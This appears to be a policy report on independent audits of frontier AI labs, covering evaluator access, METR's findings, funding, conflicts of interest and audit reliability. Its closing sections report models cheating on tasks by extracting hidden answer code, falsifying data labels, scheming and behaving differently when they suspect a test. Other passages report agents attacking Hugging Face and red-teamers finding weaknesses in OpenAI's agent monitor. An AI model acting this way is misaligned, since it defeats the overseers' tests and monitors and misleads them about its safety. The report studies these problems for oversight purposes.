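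Interviews and messages can show evaluators where to look. A casual conversation might reveal that several engineers thought a test was badly designed, which the test score would not show. Von Arx's objection is therefore about more than how many files the evaluators can open.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

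Some limits are reasonable in a first trial, since an outsider with full access to Slack would also see personal messages and secrets unrelated to safety. But OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman had promised. The best evidence of the difference now comes from the evaluators, whose agreements let them describe their limits in public.

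### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The restrictions on employees attracted more attention because of a dispute the month before. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

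The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. An employee can have a duty to brief an evaluator and still disclose something the company had good reason to protect. Whoever is right, an engineer who is unsure why colleagues lost their jobs may tell the evaluators less.

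In financial auditing, the law partly addresses this problem by barring company officers from misleading their auditors. None of the agreements with AI evaluators has the force of such a law. Clear written permission to answer an evaluator's questions would protect honest employees and make a real breach easier to identify.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report shows what an evaluator with deep access can find out and how much of it the public can read. METR did the work from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement.

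Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and review internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

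METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Other methods of calculation gave noticeably different results.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
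| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggested, which would make the recent increase smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considers this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

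News reports left out some of this caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track real-world abilities.

Readers cannot check the most important reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions was removed. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

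Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because the report is about how to make AI research faster, and publishing all of it might have helped rivals do what the report warns about. But Anthropic alone decided what to redact. An overseer without a stake in the company could have checked whether each redaction was necessary.

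Redactions mattered less in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR redacted some details, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but METR's Lucas Sato said this had no effect on the conclusions or tone. That evaluation relied on less inside information. Deeper access seems to have given METR stronger evidence for its conclusions, but the public can see a smaller share of that evidence.

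Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A PCAOB inspector or a notified body with a legal right to the records would have had a better chance of finishing the check.

The inside access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, the company thought it plausible that the overall effect exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

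This is some evidence of independence, but not a very demanding test. Dario Amodei had already named AI's role in building its successors as a leading concern when he called for a slowdown in September. A finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research therefore supported what its chief executive was saying, even if the company disliked METR's view of its wording. A report that could prevent a major Anthropic launch would be a harder test of the arrangement.

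### What happened after unfavourable findings

METR had criticised Anthropic more directly in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged in its review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and its lack of detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. With only the report to rely on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

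METR published a second review alongside the original, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is roughly how a useful audit should work, since METR found errors, Anthropic prepared to correct them, and readers could compare the two reviews. But customers were already using Opus 4.6, so the criticism came too late to delay its release. METR also accepted the overall conclusion, which gave Anthropic little reason to withdraw the model.

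In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed. If crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger extra precautions, the company's power to decide when that has happened can matter as much as the precautions.

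At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR's *Updates* notes that they found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified the fixes when it published the findings. A proper duty to respond would include a deadline and a second test.

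All these findings were only advisory or published as reports. In OpenAI's pilots, however, Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. Transluce could therefore supply the evidence and leave the decision to the committee. That division is sensible, but the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is not an outside authority.

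METR has been wary of the word "auditor" and has in the past denied that it was auditing anyone. The White House accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so a reader who hears that a company has kept its promise would still need to ask which of the two it hired and what it asked them to do.

### Who pays for METR

METR's money comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments.

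METR has also become stricter about individual donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously said it was open to donations from AI company employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

AI companies still give METR a large amount of free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering, which is a financial tie. It is not equivalent to a fee, since an evaluator has to use the model it is evaluating, but METR also uses the free access for other research. In the inequality used earlier, F for METR would include this access and the chance to do future assessments. METR's donors can replace lost fees, but not the opportunity to work inside Anthropic.

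SE Gyges's September 2026 essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* questioned whether METR could restrain the company. One reason for doubt is that some of METR's supporters have invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round.

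A METR donor who still holds Anthropic shares would lose money if a harsh report reduced the company's value, and METR would know this without being told. But this tie is weaker than a fee from Anthropic, because METR has many donors and Anthropic cannot withdraw their grants. Showing that the donations bias METR's work would require evidence such as gentler treatment of Anthropic than of its rivals.

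Donors could also bias METR towards overstating the danger from AI. Many of them fund METR because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some might give their money elsewhere if METR repeatedly found that the danger was small. An AI company could reasonably worry about this bias, just as the public worries about bias in the company's favour.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It applied this policy in November to a member of the team assessing Anthropic who had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague without one review that person's work. A stricter policy would have removed the person from the team once the talks began, but that would have been a significant loss for an assessment with only about two and a half full-time staff.

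### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist on which evaluators record how far they met those conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the 19-page standard, AEF-1, leaves large gaps. An earlier post in the series had criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1.

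The clearest gap in AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only current jobs. The question in Section 2.4 is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last week, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its November assessment despite the job talks. Bak-Coleman also points to a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist omitted the earlier job.

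Scientific journals usually ask about recent interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could easily add a similar question, which would not by itself exclude former employees from the work.

AEF-1 is somewhat broader than this one question suggests, because section 2.4 also requires evaluators to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A pending job offer fits that description, and METR disclosed the one in its team. Bak-Coleman's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the checklist. An evaluator can answer every question correctly and still omit a conflict that none of them mentions, so disclosing it depends on the evaluator's conscientiousness.

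Another objection is that a competitor of the company under evaluation may own part of the evaluator. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but it does not mention control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not by itself rule out the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority stake might influence Goodfire less than its wish to keep OpenAI as a partner.

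Bak-Coleman raises similar concerns about relatives and donors. An evaluator's sister could work at the company and own shares in it, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. Donors to an evaluation organisation can also hold stakes in AI companies that the organisation does not disclose. A small nonprofit would struggle to investigate every donor's portfolio, but it could at least ask its largest donors about their stakes and publish the answers.

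Disclosure does less to keep evaluators from being influenced by the hope of future access. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. AEF-1 can require evaluators to describe the conditions they worked under, but the company still decides whether to invite them back.

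## Ways to pay and appoint auditors without the company, and what they cost

A law could stop AI companies from choosing their auditors, paying them, or both. In an appendix to their proposal, Brundage and colleagues list the main alternatives: payment by insurers, by a regulator-run pool, by large customers in regulated industries, or by a levy on the whole industry. They found little evidence on how well any of these works and don't recommend one yet. Taxes and donations already fund some evaluators.

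| Design | Who collects the money | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | A nonprofit, from developers | The fund | The fund |
| Assignment by lot or rota | A regulator, from developers | Chance or a fixed order | The regulator |
| Insurance | An insurer, through its premiums | The insurer | The insurer and the auditor |
| Large customers | A buyers' group, from its members | The group | The group and the auditor |
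| Public funding | The state, from taxpayers | A public agency | The agency, within its budget |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, from donors | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | Donors, through the size of their grants |

### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the first design. Each leading developer would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, hire and pay the assessors, and move them to another company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

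The plan would be voluntary at first, with the Frontier Model Forum supplying the initial money. A company that disliked a report could therefore stop paying, unless a law made the levy compulsory, as Sarbanes-Oxley did for the levy that funds the PCAOB. Even a compulsory fund would depend on the industry as a whole. Developers with several seats on its board could, without discussing any particular audit, favour assessors who interpret risks narrowly.

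Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy the chips and record the spending. Google might pay a great deal and Anthropic very little unless the rules counted rented computing power.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. That movement produced the TÜV companies, including TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants. An inspection body that an industry sets up for its common safety can therefore become a business that competes for each manufacturer's fee. The fund's founding rules would need to bar assessors from selling their services directly to developers.

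### Assignment by lot or by rota

A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, charge each developer a fixed fee and assign it an auditor. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. Auditors could then no longer win future audits by pleasing developers. They could still hope for consulting work, and their staff for jobs, so the list would also need conflict-of-interest rules.

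A rota is easy to run but predictable. A developer that knows which firm will arrive in 2028 can offer it other work in 2027. A lottery prevents this, but it might send biology specialists to judge a safeguard against hacking. The regulator could hold a separate draw for each specialism, but if only two firms are in a draw, the result is still fairly predictable.

Assigning auditors by lot also removes one incentive to do good work, because in a pure lottery a careless firm is as likely to be reappointed as a careful one. An AI regulator could make up for this with back-checks and accuracy bonuses like Gujarat's, or give firms with good records better odds in the draw.

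A flat audit fee suited Gujarat's textile factories because they resemble one another. It would suit AI developers less well, since one may need a week of routine tests and another may need a long study of an unfamiliar safeguard. The regulator could instead approve a budget for each audit, but it would need staff who know what the work should cost.

### Insurers and large customers

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore think payment by insurers deserves particular attention. Two of their contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business from such a system, but the reasoning is largely sound. The insurer would choose an auditor before writing the policy and recover the cost through the premium. The developer could still look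 for an undemanding insurer, but one that is too lenient will eventually lose money on claims.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. Suppose its policy pays out at most $500 million, and the insured model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5 million of it. An audit that halved the risk would save the public $250 million a year and the insurer $2.5 million. If the audit cost $20 million, the insurer would not buy it.

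Some harms would cost the insurer nothing because the victim would not sue, as when a job applicant never learns that software marked her down. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need strong liability laws to support it, because the risks of general-purpose AI are far less local than those of cars.

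Large customers could pay auditors instead. A group of hospitals might jointly hire an auditor and refuse to buy from any developer that would not open its systems. When clothing brands and other buyers paid for factory audits, auditors reported somewhat more violations than when the factories paid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients. A buyer who pays can ask for specific tests, such as how often a model creates vulnerabilities in software. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit such measures.

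But buyers will mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A bank has more reason to pay to find out whether a model leaks its customers' data than whether it could help a stranger build a weapon. Each buyer would also prefer to read a report that other buyers had paid for. And a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers. Insurers and customers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of ordinary products, such as software that reads X-rays, than of the worst risks from frontier models.

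### Taxes and donations

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year of public money, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has much less. Public funding means the developer doesn't pay the auditor, but a government may still want its own country's companies to win, or depend on their models for defence. The auditor's staff may hope to work for a developer later. A legislature or minister can also cut the auditor's budget, as happened to the PCAOB.

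A public body can have the legal power to investigate a company without its consent, which even a well-funded nonprofit cannot give itself. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders could investigate only with OpenAI's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body that would have its own staff and the authority to compel documents and testimony, and that could bring in groups such as METR.

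In the same month, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors (Reuters, 2026). Accreditation alone, like the licences Amodei proposes, would still let a developer choose and pay a lenient firm.

Donations have grown quickly. FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose research includes testing AI safeguards, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). METR raised more than twice as much in six months of 2026. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie described philanthropy as unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It is still unpredictable, because nobody is obliged to give next year, but the objection about size looks weaker for a few well-known organisations.

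Donors can have conflicts too, since some hold shares in AI companies, as in METR's case. Others belong to a particular movement. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. An evaluator paid by donors can also audit only the companies that let it in, which may not be the ones that most need auditing.

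### What a levy would cost

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of what such work costs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had three authors, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice. OpenAI also supplied the credits to run its models, and the three used about $400,000 worth during the six-day investigation, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026).

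The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The team of three could not read that much, so they had AI models do most of the reading. To do this, they repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise their usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). A fund could have paid the bill, but OpenAI would still have controlled the limit.

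METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. At the same rate of about $67,000 a day, model use would cost $4 million over 60 days. A longer investigation might cost less per day, because nobody would be rushing to finish before the visit ended, or more, because it would cover more of the agents' activity.

The number of auditors is harder to estimate. Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat may require up to a dozen people to collect the evidence. The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks, and six companies signed the White House accord, so auditing every company for every risk at once would take up to 12 × 4 × 6 = 288 people. The following example rounds this to 300 and assumes each person costs $600,000 a year in pay and overheads. Britain's institute spends up to £660,000 per technical employee, but that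 figure also covers computing and other staff.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors and investigators | 300 at $600,000 | $180 million |
| Model use in short investigations | 20 at $400,000 | $8 million |
| Model use in long investigations | 10 at $4 million | $40 million |
| Model use and computing for regular audits | A guess | $52 million |
| **Total** | | **$280 million** |

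In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion and Anthropic's was roughly $5 billion. If those two had paid the whole levy, it would have taken about 1.6 percent of their combined revenue. Both have grown quickly since, and if their combined revenue has tripled, the share would be about 0.5 percent. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had combined revenue of about $600 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If all four companies shared the levy, it would come to about 0.05 percent of their combined revenue.

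What the levy is charged on therefore matters more to the companies than the total amount raised. A levy on all revenue would make Google and Meta pay almost everything, while a levy on AI revenue would lead to disputes over how much search advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. A levy on the computing power used to train and run frontier models might be fairer, though a regulator would have to measure that use.

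Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year in evaluation, more than the whole levy in this example. The money evidently exists, and a pool could distribute it without letting one developer choose the recipients. About $100 million of the $280 million would buy computing and model access, much of it from the developers themselves. A law could require developers to provide these free to official investigators, who would then not need to stay on good terms with the company to get them.

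### Too few auditors

The example's 300 qualified people are harder to find than its $280 million. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, about as many as the example needs, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI across nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. It has sent six people to Anthropic. Sending six to each company in the White House accord would take 36 people, more than its entire technical staff, and would leave nobody to develop new tests or investigate incidents.

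More money helps only gradually, because training new researchers takes longer than raising salaries. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote while appealing for donations that METR must compete directly with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree because the companies' pay has risen so fast. The $71 million METR has raised since then should ease this. But if every evaluator raises salaries to attract the same few hundred people, the field will spend more without doing many more audits.

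Small evaluators must also protect what companies show them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with a copy of a frontier developer's internal records would be a more attractive target, so part of any levy would have to pay for security staff.

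The shortage is less severe for some tasks. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests that need deep access to a model or secret information about weapons. Private firms would audit management and computer security under public supervision, and many firms already do conventional security audits. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover frontier developers broadly at the lower assurance levels, but could not meet demand if every company wanted the highest level. A law could therefore begin with basic audits for everyone and reserve the scarcest specialists for the most capable models.

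Stein and colleagues also expect a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States to need hundreds of auditing staff. They based this figure on comparisons between the AI industry and aviation, nuclear power and other regulated industries, and call it a rough first estimate. They assumed the American generative AI industry was worth $25 billion in 2024. It has grown a great deal since, so the estimate is probably low now. But AI models can now do part of the work, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation.

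### Auditors who own AI shares

Many of the people best qualified to audit have worked for a frontier developer and received shares as part of their pay. An engineer might leave with $4 million of shares to become an auditor on $400,000 a year. If a harsh report lowered the company's value by 10 percent, the engineer would lose the equivalent of a year's salary, whatever the limit on audit fees.

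Selling the shares is the obvious remedy, but Koivula and Tlaie note that employees usually cannot do so for some time. A company could buy them back when an employee joins an evaluator, although it would then decide the price and perhaps which evaluators qualify. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell. Tax can also be an obstacle. American law lets federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, and Congress could extend this to accredited AI auditors.

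If an auditor's staff hold shares in a company and cannot sell them, the auditor can decline to audit that company. Anthropic and Brundage and colleagues propose rules on shares that cover only the audited company, so someone with Anthropic shares could still audit OpenAI and might gain from a harsh report. A ban on holding shares in any frontier developer would prevent this conflict of interest but exclude more people. One compromise would be to let shareholders build the tests but not judge the results.

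Besides owning shares, auditors can have personal ties to an AI company. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said the appointment came after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well placed to judge their models. They are right about the skills, but drawing auditors from such a small field makes these ties likely, so a fund or regulator should collect disclosures of them before it assigns an auditor.

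Recruiting auditors from outside the field would ease the problem, because specialists in weapons, medicine or computer security are less likely than former AI researchers to own AI shares. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Outside specialists would need time to learn how models can mislead a tester, so mixed teams would probably work best at first.

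### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

When legislators raise standards faster than certifiers can meet them, the number of certifiers can fall, as it did under the EU's medical device rules. After the PIP scandal, inspectors from the European Commission and several member states began checking notified bodies jointly in 2013. Some bodies lost their designation and others withdrew, and the number certifying medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60.

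The 2017 regulation then made every remaining body apply again, under stricter requirements on expertise and independence. When it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, member states had designated only 20. Those bodies also had more work, because the regulation required closer scrutiny of clinical evidence and moved some devices into higher risk classes.

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation and received 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published in January 2023. They still had to replace almost 23,000 older certificates, most of which would expire by May 2024. A typical assessment took 13 to 18 months, so hospitals risked losing devices that worked well.

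In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if the manufacturer applied in time and the device met certain conditions. An implant certified under the old rules, which had failed to catch PIP, could therefore stay on sale for ten years after the EU passed the new ones. By 2025 the number of designated bodies had recovered to about 50.

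Independence rules did not cause all of this. Notified bodies needed more doctors and engineers, the designation process was slow, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. Some of the fall in the number of certifiers was intended, since the weakest ones were part of the problem. Manufacturers paid their certifiers throughout, so having companies pay does not guarantee enough capacity either.

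An AI law could avoid some of these mistakes by accrediting auditors before companies have to hire them. A law for frontier models would at first cover only a handful of companies, whereas Europe has thousands of device manufacturers. The wider group of high-risk AI systems is more like medical devices. Software that reads X-rays will often need assessment by the same notified bodies that are still working through the backlog, and those bodies will also have to show that they understand AI.

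## Whether AI audits are reliable enough to decide a deployment

Even with enough auditors, a government should block a product based on their findings only if those findings are right often enough. For a narrow AI system, such as software that reads X-rays, an auditor can usually measure how often it makes errors. For a frontier model, auditors can find good reasons to stop a release, but in 2026 they could rarely show that a release was safe.

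### What a blocking decision needs

A regulator that relies on an audit to block a deployment needs a limit set in advance, a test that measures the relevant danger, and a reasonable estimate of how often the audit is wrong. The audit's result also has to hold once people are using the system.

Software that looks for tumours in X-rays can meet these conditions. The regulator might allow it to miss at most 5 percent of tumours. An auditor runs it on X-rays from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, counts the misses and calculates a margin of error. If the vendor doesn't change the software, the result stays valid until the patients or the X-ray machines change. An auditor can measure bias in hiring software in a similar way, although legislators may leave out the limit, as they did in New York's law.

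*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through the case of software that helps people assess bids for contracts. Reviews that combined the software with a human were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, below a preset limit of 5 percent, and the paper concludes that the software is safe to adopt. But consistency is easier to measure than correctness. If the human reviewers had always favoured large firms, software that copied them would have looked very consistent.

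Few AI systems have to meet an official limit on how often they fail. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and most AI standards concern procedures. Aviation, by contrast, has a standard of one in a billion for the worst failures.

Rare failures also make frontier models hard to audit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean tests a regulator would need before allowing a release. In its example, the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

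| How often an unsafe model would do the harm | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 attempts | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

Testers can manage the first number but not the last. Yet a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen 10,000 times a day in a chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day.

### Obstacles to testing frontier models

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because someone else might get the model to succeed with better instructions or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore concluded that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. OpenAI also points out that performance depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and helps it recover from mistakes.

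METR (2026) had trouble measuring what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A law that blocked models above 100 hours would have blocked or allowed Sol depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI.

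Some models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and that this made Apollo less confident about the limits of the model's abilities. Harder tests can be expensive. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of one evaluation company said that a more difficult hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

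Audits can also mislead because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A rule allows a model to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly, in at most 10 percent of cases. The model schemes in 5 percent of tests, but being tested lowers its rate by 20 percentage points. It therefore passes the test but would break the rule in ordinary use, where it would scheme in 25 percent of cases. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, because they would all have the same error.

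*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how often this could mislead a certifier. Its hypothetical system fails in 6 percent of cases, which is over the limit, but cuts its failures by 60 percent when it recognises a test. After 400 tests, the certifier would wrongly approve the system 74 percent of the time if the system recognised every test, 9 percent if it recognised half, and 0.2 percent if it recognised none.

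The evidence is mixed on whether real models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others. But overall, suspicion did not appear to change outcomes systematically. One model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some studies in which awareness of a test changed behaviour, in directions that varied between models, and others in which it made little difference. An auditor can therefore neither assume that the effect is small nor correct for it with a standard adjustment.

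In Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, so a law that required Apollo to pass or fail the model would have forced it to guess.

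Deeper access might make audits more reliable. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and the audit organisation AVERI ask developers to give outside evaluators the same access as their own testers, including to the model's internal workings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour at times the model cannot predict. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) quotes both men.

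Some obstacles come from companies' choices rather than from the science. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap. A law could fix these problems by requiring a minimum testing period and level of access.

Audit results also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing again after a major update, after the developer adds a tool such as web search, or after advances elsewhere let users get more out of the model. Such advances could make an approval outdated even if the developer had changed nothing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

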